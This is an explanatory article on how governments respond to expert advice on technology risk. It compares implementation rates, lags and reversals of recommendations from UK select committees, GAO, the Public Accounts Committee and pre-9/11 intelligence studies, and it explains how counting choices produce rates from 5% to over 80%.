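# How often and how fast governments implement expert advice on technology risk

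## From a recommendation to a working measure

Parliamentary committees, public auditors, scientific academies and expert commissions regularly give governments formal advice on how to reduce the risks of new technologies, in areas such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI). Their reports usually list recommendations, each a request for a specific government action. In Britain and the United States, the government is generally free to reject them. Emma Ireton, a legal scholar at Nottingham Trent University, writes in *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations* (2025), a briefing on British public inquiries, that this arrangement is deliberate because it leaves decisions with elected politicians, who must also weigh cost, practicality and politics.

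How often governments act on advice they are free to ignore, how long they take, and whether the resulting measures last are factual questions. The answers depend a good deal on what counts as acting.

### Who gives the advice, and who must answer it

Some of the four kinds of adviser can force a government to reply to their recommendations, but none can force it to carry them out.

A parliamentary committee is a group of legislators who take evidence on a subject and publish a report. British select committees can "send for persons, papers and records", although only the whole House can punish a refusal. That power covers evidence, while a convention covers the government's replies to reports. Under the convention, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), a guide for civil servants, departments should aim to respond within two months and should delay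 beyond six months only in exceptional circumstances. The guide mentions no penalty for a late reply, but a department that expects to be late should write to the committee with its reasons and a likely date.

Public auditors examine how government bodies spend money and run programmes. The American one, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has a firmer right to a reply. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, the head of an agency that receives a GAO recommendation must send Congress and GAO a written statement of the action "taken or planned" within 180 days. Congress added the words "or planned" in 2017, so an agency can now meet the duty by describing what it intends to do. In 2019, Congress lengthened the deadline from 60 days to 180. The duty has only ever been to report. GAO's *B-207783* (1983), a letter from one of the office's lawyers to a member of the public,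 explains that the law does not require agencies to comply, and that Congress is free to accept or reject recommendations addressed to it.

An expert commission is a body that a government appoints to study one subject, and it normally disbands after reporting. For commissions that advise the US president, the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* gives the president or a delegate one year to send Congress "either proposals for action or reasons for inaction". British public inquiries, which investigate disasters and institutional failures, have no such provision. Ireton found no legal duty to respond to an inquiry, only a convention that the government will do so within about six months. An inquiry has more power to get responses while it is still running. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse, for example, told institutions to publish their plans within six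 months of each recommendation, and it could compel witness statements from those that didn't respond, with criminal sanctions for refusal. Such powers end when the chair tells the minister that the work is complete.

Scientific academies, which are self-governing societies of leading researchers, have the weakest claim to a government response, at least in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Title 5* (2024) excludes any committee that the National Academy of Sciences creates from its definitions, so the president's one-year deadline does not apply to the academy's reports. An academy has to rely on its reputation and on the interest of the agency that wanted the study.

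### The stages

After a report is published, the government issues a formal written response that identifies which recommendations it accepts. A recommendation is accepted when the government states that it agrees to do what the adviser recommended, in full or in part. It is implemented when there is evidence, such as a law in force, a budget line, a new office, or a changed procedure, that someone then took the recommended action in full or in part, whatever the government first replied. Reducing the risk takes two further stages: somebody has to enforce the measure, and the measure has to make the harm less likely or less severe.

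A government can accept a recommendation without firmly committing to act on it. In 2024 a House of Lords committee reported on the public inquiry system. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) labels most of the committee's recommendations "accept", "under consideration", "unable to accept" or "already implemented". Two recommendations about ministers' accountability to Parliament are labelled "accept", but the text beneath describes them as a matter for Parliament and commits the government only to publishing guidance and giving Parliament a further update. Another recommendation, on how ministers announce an inquiry and its chair, is labelled "under consideration", although according to the committee the government had agreed to it in 2014.

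The people who accept a recommendation may also leave their jobs before it is implemented. Ireton notes that implementation can outlast several governments, while ministers, advisers and senior officials change jobs and priorities shift, and that accepted advice is often diluted, delayed or forgotten. In its 2025 reply, the British government admitted to "insufficient transparency and accountability" over advice that earlier governments had accepted.

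Suppose that in March 2010 a parliamentary committee recommends that operators of delivery drones report every loss of control to the transport ministry within three days. The government accepts the recommendation in May. The ministry runs a consultation, the minister moves to another post, an election is held, and nobody returns to the draft regulation. In 2020 the files still list the recommendation as accepted, but operators are still not reporting losses of control.

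Suppose instead that the government rejects the proposal in May 2010 because it thinks voluntary reporting works well enough. In March 2016 a drone falls into a crowded street. A new government quickly makes reporting compulsory, but gives operators seven days to report. The ministry has now partly implemented a recommendation it once rejected. The lag, the time from a recommendation's publication to its implementation, is six years. If a later budget cut closes the office that collects the reports, the case also includes a reversal, which is the loss of an implemented measure through repeal, budget cuts or closure.

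Anyone who reads only the government response will misunderstand both cases. The response is still useful because it appears early and is easy to find, but it records only what the government intended to do.

### Why "how often?" has several answers

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. If governments implemented 30 of 100 comparable recommendations, the base rate is 30%. The cases the forecaster chooses as comparable are the reference class. For a new recommendation on AI, that class might be everything parliamentary committees have ever proposed, only proposals about technology, or only proposals for new legal duties on companies. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples, so chance affects the base rate more.

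Even with the class settled, the same events can produce very different rates. In an invented example, a report makes 20 recommendations. Five years after publication, the government has carried out five in full and four in part, and has taken no identifiable action on the other 11. Officials had begun work on two of the five fully implemented recommendations before the report appeared. Four of the 11 are so vague that no one could tell whether the government had followed them. Only two of the nine full or partial actions happened within two years of publication.

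| What the analyst counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full action only | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Full or partial action | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Full or partial action, leaving out vague recommendations | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| Full action only, giving no credit for work already under way | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Full or partial action within two years | 2 of 20 | 10% |

All five rates are correct, and a critic of the government and a minister could each quote one honestly.

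How to count partial action is the hardest of these choices to settle by rule. A seven-day reporting deadline in place of a three-day one keeps most of what the committee wanted, while a voluntary code in place of a legal duty may keep very little, yet both could be recorded as "partly implemented". Vague wording can also raise or lower the implementation rate. Ireton advises inquiries against phrases such as "the Government should consider", because they leave it unclear who has to do what. Such phrases also make grading nearly meaningless, because a strict analyst will find nothing to count and a generous one will count a single meeting.

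A different problem arises when a recommendation covers work already under way. The Lords committee wanted the law to require ministers to get a senior judge's consent before appointing a serving judge to run an inquiry. In its 2025 reply, the British government said that this was already standard practice and that it would consider whether the law needed changing. An analyst would count the recommendation as implemented if judging it by what ministers do, but not if reading it as a request for legislation.

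Then there is the length of the wait. A rate means little without a period attached, and the cleanest way to attach one is to take only the recommendations published at least *t* years ago and ask what share of them governments implemented within *t* years:

base rate at *t* years = (recommendations implemented within *t* years of publication) ÷ (all recommendations published at least *t* years ago)

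Average lags make governments look faster than they are, because they count only the recommendations that led to action. In the invented report, the average covers nine recommendations and leaves out the eleven not yet acted on. The problem is worse for recent sets of recommendations, since a set published three years ago cannot include a six-year lag.

Repeated advice also makes the starting point unclear. In 2024 the Lords committee put 25 recommendations from a 2014 report to the government again, and one more in modified form. If ministers act on one of them in 2027, the lag will be three years or thirteen, depending on which report it is counted from. The longer figure seems better for measuring how long a good idea takes to be adopted, though the shorter one may be more useful for understanding what finally moved the government.

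Two less visible choices also affect the result. The first is the unit of counting. Ireton notes that the Mid Staffordshire inquiry into failings at an English hospital trust made 290 recommendations, while an inquiry into children's care in Jersey made eight. Pooling the recommendations gives the hospital inquiry about 36 times the weight of the Jersey one. The second choice is whether to separate small changes from large ones, as researchers did in a study of British select committees described by the Nuffield Foundation. Without that separation, a request to revise a form counts the same as a request to reverse a policy.

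The other choice is who grades progress. Ireton distinguishes oversight, in which the responsible bodies report their own progress, from scrutiny, in which someone independent verifies it. Departments have an obvious reason to grade themselves generously, yet many trackers, the published records that revisit recommendations and grade their progress, depend on self-reporting, including the UK Government's own *Public Inquiries* collection.

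Given those choices, three quantities describe what happens to a set of recommendations: the share that governments implement, the time they take to do so, and the share of implemented measures that they later reverse. They have to be read together. If governments implement half of the recommendations and later reverse a fifth of those measures, 40% of the original set is still in force. If the typical lag is also six years, most of the measures will not be in place for a risk that arrives three years after the advice.

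### Whether the advice caused the action, and whether the action worked

A high rate of implementation does not prove that advisers have much influence. In the drone case, the accident prompted the government to act. The committee's report may have given officials a rule to adopt, or they may have written the same rule without reading the report. Determining what the advice contributed would require knowing what the government would have done without it, and that is rarely on record.

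Inquiries often test draft recommendations with the officials who would have to carry them out, and Ireton encourages the practice because it makes the final versions more workable. It probably also raises the implementation rate by removing some proposals that a department would have refused. An adviser who recommends only what the government is already willing to do will change little, despite a high implementation rate.

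The share of recommendations implemented can also understate what advisers achieve. *Select committees under scrutiny*, a study of committees in the 2010–15 parliament by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, points out that an inquiry can influence a department while it is still taking evidence. A minister who expects hard questions may fix the problem before the report comes out, and the analyst will then record the fix as work already under way, without crediting the committee. The study adds that governments gain little from evaluations that credit committees for improvements, and that slow, long-term influence can matter as much as changes that are easier to trace. Whether the share implemented overstates or understates advisers' influence probably varies from one adviser to the next.

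Implementing a recommendation may not reduce the risk. Drone operators might ignore the reporting rule because no one inspects them, or they might comply and send reports that no one reads. Some Australian inquiries have tried to address this problem by recommending an independent implementation monitor. The state of Victoria appointed the first, with a staff of four, after its 2009 bushfires. According to Ireton, monitors visit sites instead of relying on written assurances, and check both whether a measure exists and whether it is achieving its purpose.

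Even a good monitor has little evidence of whether a safety rule has reduced the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose that a certain kind of accident has a 2% chance of happening in any year and that a new rule cuts the chance to 1%. Halving the risk is a large success, but the chance of five years without an accident is about 95% with the rule and about 90% without it. An observer could therefore learn almost nothing from five accident-free years about whether the rule had worked.

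## Parliamentary committees: how many recommendations are carried out

The best evidence on what governments do with a legislature's advice comes from the British House of Commons. In *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, political scientists at University College London, tracked recommendations that seven of its select committees made between 1997 and 2010. By their count, the government implemented 44% of the recommendations whose outcome they could check, in full or in part, and 25% in full. It implemented recommendations that would reverse or substantially alter existing policy much less often, at 21%.

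The government either had no such count of its own or would not produce one. In March 1983, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, an MP asked for a list of the select committee recommendations that ministers had accepted. The minister John Biffen said this "would not be practicable". The departmental committees, each of which oversees one ministry, had published more than 130 reports since 1979, some with as many as 100 recommendations. The Nuffield Foundation, which funded Russell and Benton's work, estimates that select committees published almost 1,500 inquiry reports between 1997 and 2010, with about 19,000 recommendations to central government.

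### How Russell and Benton counted

Russell and Benton took 1,831 recommendations clearly aimed at central government, roughly a tenth of the estimated total, from the reports of the seven committees they studied. They coded each one by what it asked for, such as publishing information, writing guidance, doing research, spending money or changing the law, and by how big a change it would mean. They grouped requests to continue an existing policy with requests for minor adjustments, and counted requests to reverse a policy as large changes.

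The medium group ranged from requests for more resources to requests to amend an Act of Parliament, so Caygill later split it into three in *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament*.

Russell and Benton then matched each recommendation with the government response and graded the response on a scale from full acceptance to outright rejection, with replies that did neither in the middle. They also looked for evidence of what the government had actually done. To learn about kinds of influence that are hard to count, they interviewed 56 people, including committee chairs, members and staff, and civil servants.

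The 44% covers only 1,334 of the 1,831 recommendations, because the outcome of the other 497, a little over a quarter, could not be measured. If the government had implemented none of those 497, the rate for the whole sample would be 32%, and if it had implemented all of them, 59%. Neither extreme is likely. Applying the 44% to a new recommendation assumes that it is specific enough to check, and many committee recommendations are not.

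The counts of failures also need care, because the totals row in one of the report's implementation tables swaps two categories. Adding up the columns gives 259 recommendations for which the researchers found no evidence of implementation, and 201 for which they found evidence that the government had not acted. Subtraction leaves about 290 more, which presumably made some progress but too little to count as partial implementation.

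The order of those two numbers matters because missing evidence is a weaker sign of failure than evidence of inaction. A department can change an internal procedure without announcing it. If departments had done so in all 259 cases, the implementation rate would rise from 44% to about 63%. That is surely too high, since a researcher who finds no trace of a policy is usually right that none exists. Still, any change that researchers missed makes the 44% too low.

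The recommendations behind the 44% had also been open to action for different lengths of time. The Nuffield Foundation dates the project from April 2010 to March 2011, so the government had had more than a decade to act on the oldest recommendations and only about a year to act on the newest. The figure would probably be higher if every recommendation were followed for ten years, but how much higher depends on how quickly governments carry out the recommendations they act on.

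Labour was in power for almost the whole period, so the sample can show how Labour ministers treated different kinds of request, but it gives little evidence of how another party would have treated them.

### What the government response predicts

The government accepted 40% of the 1,831 recommendations in full or in part, and 12% in full. How many were later carried out varied greatly with the government's initial response.

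| Government response | Later implemented, in full or in part |
|---|---|
| Fully accepted | 84% |
| Partly accepted | 58% |
| Neither accepted nor rejected | 33% |
| Partly rejected | 21% |
| Rejected | 6% |

This may be the study's most useful result for forecasters, because the government usually responds to a recommendation long before it acts on it. Before the response, the best single estimate of the chance that a measurable recommendation will be carried out is 44%. Full acceptance nearly doubles that estimate, and outright rejection cuts it to about 6%.

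About one in six of the recommendations that ministers fully accepted were not implemented even in part. Among those they partly accepted, the share was more than two in five. In both cases, the government had made a written commitment to Parliament.

A third of the recommendations in the middle row were at least partly implemented, although a committee could reasonably read the replies to them as polite refusals. Such a reply might welcome the committee's interest, describe some existing work and commit to nothing.

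The government fully implemented more recommendations than it had fully accepted. It fully accepted 12% of 1,831, or about 220, and fully implemented 25% of 1,334, or about 334. So it must have fully implemented at least around a hundred recommendations that ministers had earlier declined to accept in full. Caygill lists this as a known problem with using acceptance to measure impact, along with governments accepting recommendations and then doing nothing.

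For the same reason, the similarity of the two overall rates is misleading. The Nuffield Foundation's summary reports that governments accepted around 40% of recommendations and implemented "a similar proportion". Governments often carry out the recommendations they accept, but the accepted and implemented groups overlap only in part.

The 84% also does not measure how much accepting a recommendation makes a department act on it. Departments find it easiest to accept what they already intend to do, and they would have done much of it without being asked. The figure is probably too high for recommendations that a minister accepted unwillingly under pressure from a committee. It is probably too high for large changes as well, because small requests are easier both to accept and to finish, so the fully accepted group is likely to contain few large ones.

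### Large changes, new laws and new issues

The next table gives the implementation rate for recommendations of each size and for two smaller groups that overlap the size categories: requests for legislation, and recommendations from agenda-setting reports, in which a committee tried to interest the government in a new issue. The last column gives a standard 95% range, calculated here from the published counts and percentages, to show how far chance alone could have moved each rate.

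| Group | Measurable recommendations | Implemented, in full or in part | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change or small change | 518 | 61% | 57–65% |
| Medium change | 700 | 35% | 32–39% |
| Large change | 85 | 21% | 14–31% |
| Legislation | 74 | 38% | 28–49% |
| Agenda-setting reports | 32 | 31% | 18–49% |

The real uncertainty in the bottom three rows is wider than the table shows, because the ranges treat each recommendation as independent. Recommendations from one report reach the same minister in the same month, and they tend to succeed or fail together. The 21% for large changes is based on 18 successes, and the 31% for agenda-setting reports is based on ten.

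Even so, chance cannot explain how steeply the success rate falls as requests get larger. Small requests made up only about two-fifths of the sample but supplied about 316 of the roughly 587 successes, or 54%. The headline rate of 44% therefore largely measures how often governments agree to make minor adjustments or to carry on as before.

The Nuffield Foundation puts the success rate for "significant policy changes" at around a third. That matches the table if medium and large changes are combined, since 263 of those 785 recommendations succeeded. But there were eight medium recommendations for every large one, so the combined rate is a poor guide to how often large changes succeeded.

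The small groups matter most here because committees' recommendations about new technologies can require large changes. Suppose a committee wants companies to obtain a licence before selling a product that no regulator yet covers. The committee would first have to persuade ministers that they are responsible for the product. The government would then have to pass a law, find or create an office to issue the licences, and pay for it. The 518 small requests make the average more reliable, but they have little in common with such a proposal. A forecaster who gave the proposal a 44% chance would be using about twice the rate for large changes.

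It is debatable whether the licensing proposal belongs in the large-change group, because the definition depends on existing policy and a new technology may have no policy to reverse. A coder might call the licence a large change because it ends a policy of leaving companies alone, or a medium one because the medium group already included amendments to Acts of Parliament. A plausible starting point is therefore between 21% and 35%.

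The need for legislation seems to be less of an obstacle by itself than one might expect. The 38% for legislative requests is below the overall rate, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Caygill reports that Benton and Russell, in a 2013 article on the same project, found no statistically significant evidence that asking for legislation made acceptance less likely. Requests for disclosure and guidance were significantly more likely to be accepted. A legislative request can be as modest as correcting a clause in a bill that the government is already taking through Parliament. How far a recommendation departs from current policy appears to matter more than whether it requires legislation.

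Newer British studies cover narrower sets of inquiries. Elston and Zhang have traced the recommendations of the Public Accounts Committee, which draws on the national auditor's reports and makes rather different kinds of requests. Caygill studied all 20 full inquiries that committees of either House held between 2005 and 2017 into how existing Acts were working. Caygill split up recommendations that contained several requests, which gave 504 in all, and graded the action each called for on a six-step scale from none to large. The government was more likely to reject recommendations that called for stronger action. This supports Russell and Benton's pattern, but only for the government's replies, because Caygill did not trace implementation.

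Caygill also found that the committees mostly recommended weaker action, and there are signs that they chose politically easy subjects. Seventeen of the 20 Acts dated from the Labour governments of 1997 to 2010. By the time of the study, committees had examined two of the 70 Acts from the following coalition's first two parliamentary sessions that were due for departmental review. Caygill leaves the reason open, but reviewing the laws of a party that has left office spares ministers from admitting their own mistakes, so a success rate from such inquiries would not apply to committees that challenge the current government.

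Benton and Russell raised the possibility that committees deliberately make weak recommendations to look influential. If so, the share of published recommendations that call for large changes understates how many large changes committee members thought necessary. The large changes they did recommend may also be those with the strongest case or the most support, in which case the 21% rate would overstate how often government would have carried out the ones they left out.

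### Why other studies give anything from 5% to 63%

Other studies of committees have produced very different rates, mostly because their authors counted different things.

The lowest rate, about 5%, comes from Hindmoor, Larkin and Kennon's *Assessing the Influence of Select Committees in the UK*, which followed the House of Commons Education and Skills Committee from 1997 to 2005. They looked for the committee's recommendations in later legislation and, according to Caygill, did not measure other kinds of action. This test is unlikely to give a high rate, because few recommendations may call for legislation. In Russell and Benton's measurable sample, only 74 of 1,334 (about 6%) did. If the education committee's recommendations were similar, most of them could have been carried out without appearing in legislation. Hindmoor and colleagues also examined the committee's influence on Parliament,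 the media and the political parties, and interviewed politicians and civil servants. They found examples of influence but had trouble finding a pattern.

A 1993 study by Derek Hawes of committees and environmental policy is at the high end of the British range. Caygill reports that Hawes combined case studies and interviews with an analysis of government responses, and found that the government accepted 60% of recommendations. Russell and Benton's comparable figure, also for acceptance, is 40%. The difference may come from the subject, the period, or how strictly each author read vague replies. Weak recommendations could also have raised Hawes's figure. Without a breakdown by size of recommendation, the 60% is a poor guide to how often the government accepts large requests. Michael Rush, another scholar of Parliament, published rates of 27% and 35%, both below Russell and Benton's.

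The highest figure is Australian. Monk, in *A statistical analysis of government responses to committee reports*, took the reports that committees of the federal parliament published between the elections of 2001 and 2004, put them in random order, and worked through 196 of them to find 76 that asked the government to do something new. For 48 of the 76, or 63.2%, the government accepted at least one recommendation. Monk proposed this as a minimum standard of effectiveness for a report, which is a reasonable use for it. As an estimate of how often governments accept advice, it would be badly misleading, because a report with many recommendations has many chances to pass. If a government accepts each recommendation with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then for a report with *n* recommendations:

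chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a report passes when the government accepts at least one of its recommendations, a report with ten recommendations, each with an independent 10% chance of acceptance, passes 65% of the time, even though the government rejects nine out of ten recommendations on average.

Monk's average acceptance rate, 35.2%, is the fairer comparison with Russell and Benton's 40%, but the two studies used different rules. Monk excluded requests to continue an existing policy, because committees can word recommendations to be easy for the government to accept. Russell and Benton included such requests among small changes. Monk also classified replies by their content, regardless of their headings. A reply that agreed "in principle" counted as a rejection, because it usually meant that no new action would follow. A reply that the matter was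 still under examination counted as an acceptance, because the government had not ruled out acting and could have refused more quickly. This last rule is generous, but the government seldom gave such replies, so it cannot have raised the average much.

How unanswered reports are counted affects the result most. The Australian government had responded to only 54 of the 76 reports by the time of the study, and the 35.2% average counts the other 22 as having no recommendations accepted. If Monk had left those 22 out, the average would have been about 50%, and 89% of reports would have had at least one recommendation accepted. An analyst who works only from published government responses will leave out unanswered reports, perhaps without noticing.

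Monk's average also weights every report equally, whereas Russell and Benton's rates weight every recommendation equally. If governments accept a smaller share of the recommendations in long reports, averaging by report will produce the higher number.

Who controlled the committee mattered more than any of these rules. Joint committees of the two chambers had an average acceptance rate of 54.0%, compared with 13.6% for Senate references committees, on which the opposition had the majority. Monk attributes the gap to the opposition using references committees to challenge the government, while joint committees carried the authority and consensus of both chambers. In Monk's data, reports with cross-party agreement or press coverage also tended to be more successful. This doesn't prove that a unanimous report changes a minister's mind, because committees may agree most readily on requests that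 the government would have granted anyway.

Committees can do well on one of the two Australian measures and poorly on the other. Seven of the ten reports from lower house committees won at least one acceptance, but their average acceptance rate was only 22.4%. These committees also received the largest share of replies saying that the government was already doing what they asked. Monk took this as some evidence that the committees, where the government held the majority and controlled the choice of subject, were holding low-risk inquiries. Senate committees examining bills had the reverse pattern. The government accepted something from only five of their 13 reports, but it accepted an average of nearly 80% of the recommendations in those five. The groups are small enough that one or two reports could change these results.

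After allowing for these differences, the British and Australian results are similar. Removing the small changes from Russell and Benton's sample, roughly as Monk's exclusions did, leaves an implementation rate of 34%. Monk's 35.2% measures promises rather than action, and the studies cover different countries and years, so the match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that for requests to do something new, a rate of about a third is more realistic than the higher figures in circulation.

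### What counting leaves out

Many people who study committees object that counts of implemented recommendations leave out the committees' most important influence. Russell and Benton shared this concern and identified seven other kinds of influence, which the Nuffield Foundation lists. These include drawing evidence together, changing ministers' priorities, exposing failures and generating fear, meaning that officials behave differently because a committee might one day question them. The Institute for Government also observed that a department may fix a problem while the inquiry is still going on.

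*The Role of Select Committees*, a book chapter on how committees affect legislation at Westminster, reports that select committees had extensive influence on 12 bills chosen as case studies, despite their limited formal role in making law. They helped to set the policy agenda, informed other members and encouraged amendments.

An earlier study by Michael Tolley was less encouraging. Tolley counted references in debates to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights and looked for the committee's effect on laws and court decisions. According to Caygill's summary, the government mostly ignored the committee's views while drafting bills, and the committee could not stop bills from passing. The two findings are compatible, because a committee can change the details of many bills without being able to block one. Neither can be turned into a success rate, because a case study can show that a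 committee influenced a bill but not how many other attempts failed.

The effect of early action on the measured implementation rate depends on how researchers code it. Suppose an inquiry finds ten problems. The department fixes three during the hearings because it expects a critical report, and three more after publication.

The department fixes six of the ten problems, three of them before the report comes out, and the implementation rate depends on how those three are counted. If the committee leaves them out, it makes seven recommendations and the government implements three, a rate of 43%. If the committee keeps all ten and the analyst asks only whether each measure now exists, the rate is 60%. Monk's rule gives 30%, because it counts anything the government put in place before the report came out as a rejection. Monk acknowledged that the rule was arbitrary and missed what he called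 "bureaucratic anticipation", but preferred it because it was clear and allowed consistent decisions.

An analyst can also overstate the committee's influence by crediting it with early fixes that the department had planned before anyone announced an inquiry. Interviews help a little, but civil servants have reasons to say that the department was going to act anyway, and committee chairs have reasons to deny it. No one has a reliable figure for how much influence is overstated or understated, so the 44% cannot be corrected for either error.

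Influence through public debate is even harder to place in time. Hawes concluded that committees' influence was not always direct or visible and could build up over a long period. An idea a committee raises may become law years later, after another body has recommended it again and a minister has taken it up as a personal cause. Researchers who follow each recommendation for a few years will record this as a failure, while those who work backwards from the law may credit the idea to its most recent advocate.

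As a measure of whether committees are worth having, the counts are incomplete and probably unfair to them. The objection is much weaker when the counts are used to forecast whether a published recommendation will lead to a working measure. By the time a report appears, the department has had its chance to act early, and the remaining requests tend to be those it was not already willing to meet. Russell and Benton's rates describe these remaining requests. While an inquiry is still taking evidence, a forecaster should allow some extra chance that the department will act before the committee reports.

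## Auditors and expert commissions: why success rates range from 10% to over 80%

Some advisers do far better than parliamentary committees, and others do far worse. GAO, the American public auditor, reports that agencies implement about three-quarters of its recommendations within five years. The political scientist Amy Zegart examined 12 studies from the decade before the attacks of 11 September 2001 that proposed reforms to US intelligence agencies. She found that the government had fully implemented only 10% of their proposals. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success, and the rest must come from differences in the requests, the advisers or the circumstances.

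### GAO's rate and what it covers

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, GAO made 1,833 new recommendations on subjects ranging from navy maintenance to student loans, a small part of them on AI. Its staff generally check on past recommendations at least once a year and post the results in a public database, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The auditors, rather than the agencies, therefore judge whether a recommendation has been implemented.

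Auditors keep a recommendation open until the agency fully implements it or it is no longer valid. If an agency abolishes the programme that the auditors wanted it to fix, for example, they can close the recommendation as not implemented. Suppose that agencies implement 75 of 100 recommendations, the auditors close 10 that no longer apply, and 15 stay open. The implementation rate is 75%, but counting every closed recommendation as implemented would give 85%. Partly implemented recommendations also stay open, so GAO's measure should be stricter than the one behind Russell and Benton's 44% for British select committees, which included partial action.

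The share of GAO recommendations implemented within four years stayed between 75% and 77% from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2023, then fell to 70% in fiscal 2024. The fiscal 2025 figure was 77%, but by then GAO had lengthened the window to five years, saying that problems increasingly involve several agencies and take longer to fix. Its past data suggested that about 70% of recommendations would be implemented after four years and 74% after five, so the extra year would normally account for about four of the seven points. If GAO counts back from the reporting year, the fiscal 2024 and 2025 figures both describe recommendations made in fiscal 2020, and the increase shows agencies finishing old work rather than responding better to new advice.

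Even a five-year window misses some recommendations that are eventually implemented. In 2016 the auditors recommended minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve people with student loans. The Department of Education set those minimums in October 2024, when the recommendation already counted as a failure in the four-year rate.

By August 2025, agencies had implemented about 84% of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations the office had made since 2010. Agencies had had 15 years to act on some of these and only months to act on others, so the 84% cannot be compared directly with the 77% and does not show that agencies take advice on cybersecurity more seriously than other advice.

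GAO also measures its own performance by the implementation rate, with a target of 80%. That gives its auditors a reason to grade generously, although the public database makes that harder to hide. It also gives them a reason to recommend things that agencies are likely to do.

### The Public Accounts Committee

The nearest British equivalent is the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which works from National Audit Office reports. Departments accept nearly 90% of its recommendations, according to Elston and Zhang, compared with 40% for the committees Russell and Benton studied. The committee deals mainly with departments' spending, for which it holds each department's most senior civil servant personally responsible. It also has an ally in the Treasury, which shares its interest in value for money.

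In December 2010 the House of Commons passed a motion from the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, calling on the government to implement every committee recommendation it had accepted. It also asked ministers to explain to the House any they had not implemented within a year. The Treasury published the first progress report in January 2012 and had issued 16 by late 2021.

Elston and Zhang followed 524 accepted actions from the committee's 2010–12 reports through the first 14 of these progress reports, which run to November 2020. By then departments had reported 93.7% of the actions as implemented. They had withdrawn their acceptance of 2.7%, and new reports or policies had overtaken another 1.5%. Departments gave no update on a further 1.5%, and only one action was still in progress.

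The 93.7% excludes recommendations that departments rejected at the start. Multiplying it by the acceptance rate gives roughly 84% for all the committee's recommendations. This is similar to the auditors' figure for cybersecurity, but the British figure relies on departments' own reports, some of which were misleading. In 2011 the committee asked the Department of Health to clarify its rules on personal budgets for social care and develop a complaints process. The department moved its deadline three times, to April 2016, then reported the action complete without the appeal system it had promised, offering only future work on appeals by 2020. The environment department closed another action by pointing to material that was already public, without doing the review it had promised.

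Nobody knows how common such cases are, because Elston and Zhang did not compare each request with what the department delivered. If one in ten of the actions reported as implemented fell seriously short, the rate would drop from 84% to about 76%, close to the American auditors' general rate. Nearly half would have to fall seriously short for the rate to drop to the select committees' 44%.

### Zegart's count of intelligence reforms

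Intelligence reform before 2001 is the best-documented case of a government taking little of the advice it received. In *Spying Blind*, a book on why the CIA and FBI adapted so slowly to terrorism, Zegart (2007) collected 559 recommendations from 12 unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism published between 1991 and 2001. She dropped 20 that contained no actionable step or dealt narrowly with saving money, and another 25 whose outcome was still unclear after discussions with three key sources. That left 514, of which 340 concerned the intelligence agencies.

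Zegart traced what happened to the 340 recommendations by examining government documents and interviewing people who had worked on the studies or in the agencies concerned. Zegart required at least two sources for each recommendation and recorded the more favourable answer when they disagreed. Before the attacks, the government had fully implemented 35 of the recommendations, partly implemented 30, and implemented seven to an unknown extent. It had taken no action on the other 268, or 79%.

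The well-known 10% covers only full implementation. Adding the partial and uncertain cases gives 72 of 340, or 21%, which is the better figure to compare with the 44% for select committees. The 21% happens to match the rate for large changes in Russell and Benton's sample.

In her book, Zegart describes "several" of the 35 full successes as minor recommendations for further study of a problem, but in her blog post *9/11* (2007) she says they were "mostly" of that kind. If most of them were requests for more study, the government fully carried out fewer than 18 substantive reforms, or about 5% of the total.

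The interviews took place between June 2003 and January 2005, after the September 11 attacks. Zegart expected officials close to the process to overstate progress, and those in the agencies had good reason to. People who had written the studies may have been tempted to understate it, because the attacks made ignored warnings look prescient. Recording the more favourable answer protects against understatement only when the two sources disagree.

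The government had more than three and a half years before the attacks to act on most of the recommendations, so a lack of time cannot be the main reason it fully implemented so few. The last of the studies appeared only months before them, but six studies, with 227 of the 340 recommendations, dated from 1997 or earlier. Even if all 35 full successes came from those six, the government would have fully implemented only 15% of their recommendations. Agencies fully implement at least 70% of the American auditors' recommendations in about the same time.

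The 10% covers expert commissions and other sources combined, although people often read it as a rate for commissions alone. By Zegart's figures, the six commissions among the 12 studies made 97 of the 340 recommendations. Another 80 came from three think-tank reports, and the other 163 came from inside government, including 74 from the staff of a congressional committee and 54 from the FBI's own strategic plan. The published totals do not show how the commissions' success rate compared with that of the other sources.

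Joshua Rovner and Austin Long challenged an earlier version of Zegart's argument in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), an exchange in *International Security*. They objected that Zegart had assumed, without good reason, that new threats required a reorganisation, and had favoured centralisation whatever the circumstances. They also denied that the September 11 attacks resulted from a failure to adapt, arguing that the agencies had given accurate strategic warning of the terrorist threat and good tactical warning of the attacks. They considered September 11 a national failure rather than an intelligence failure.

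These objections concern whether the government was wrong to leave some reforms undone, not how many it carried out. If Rovner and Long are right, some of the 268 ignored recommendations were bad advice, and the government was right to ignore those. Either way, a forecaster who only wants to know how often governments act on such proposals can still use the count.

### The 9/11 Commission

The 9/11 Commission, which Congress created to investigate the attacks, made 41 recommendations in its July 2004 report. The most important was to create a director of national intelligence with authority over all the intelligence agencies, and another was to set up a national counterterrorism centre. According to *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011), President George W. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed the changes, but public support for the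 commission wore down their opposition. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created both the post and the centre, became law in December 2004, five months after the report.

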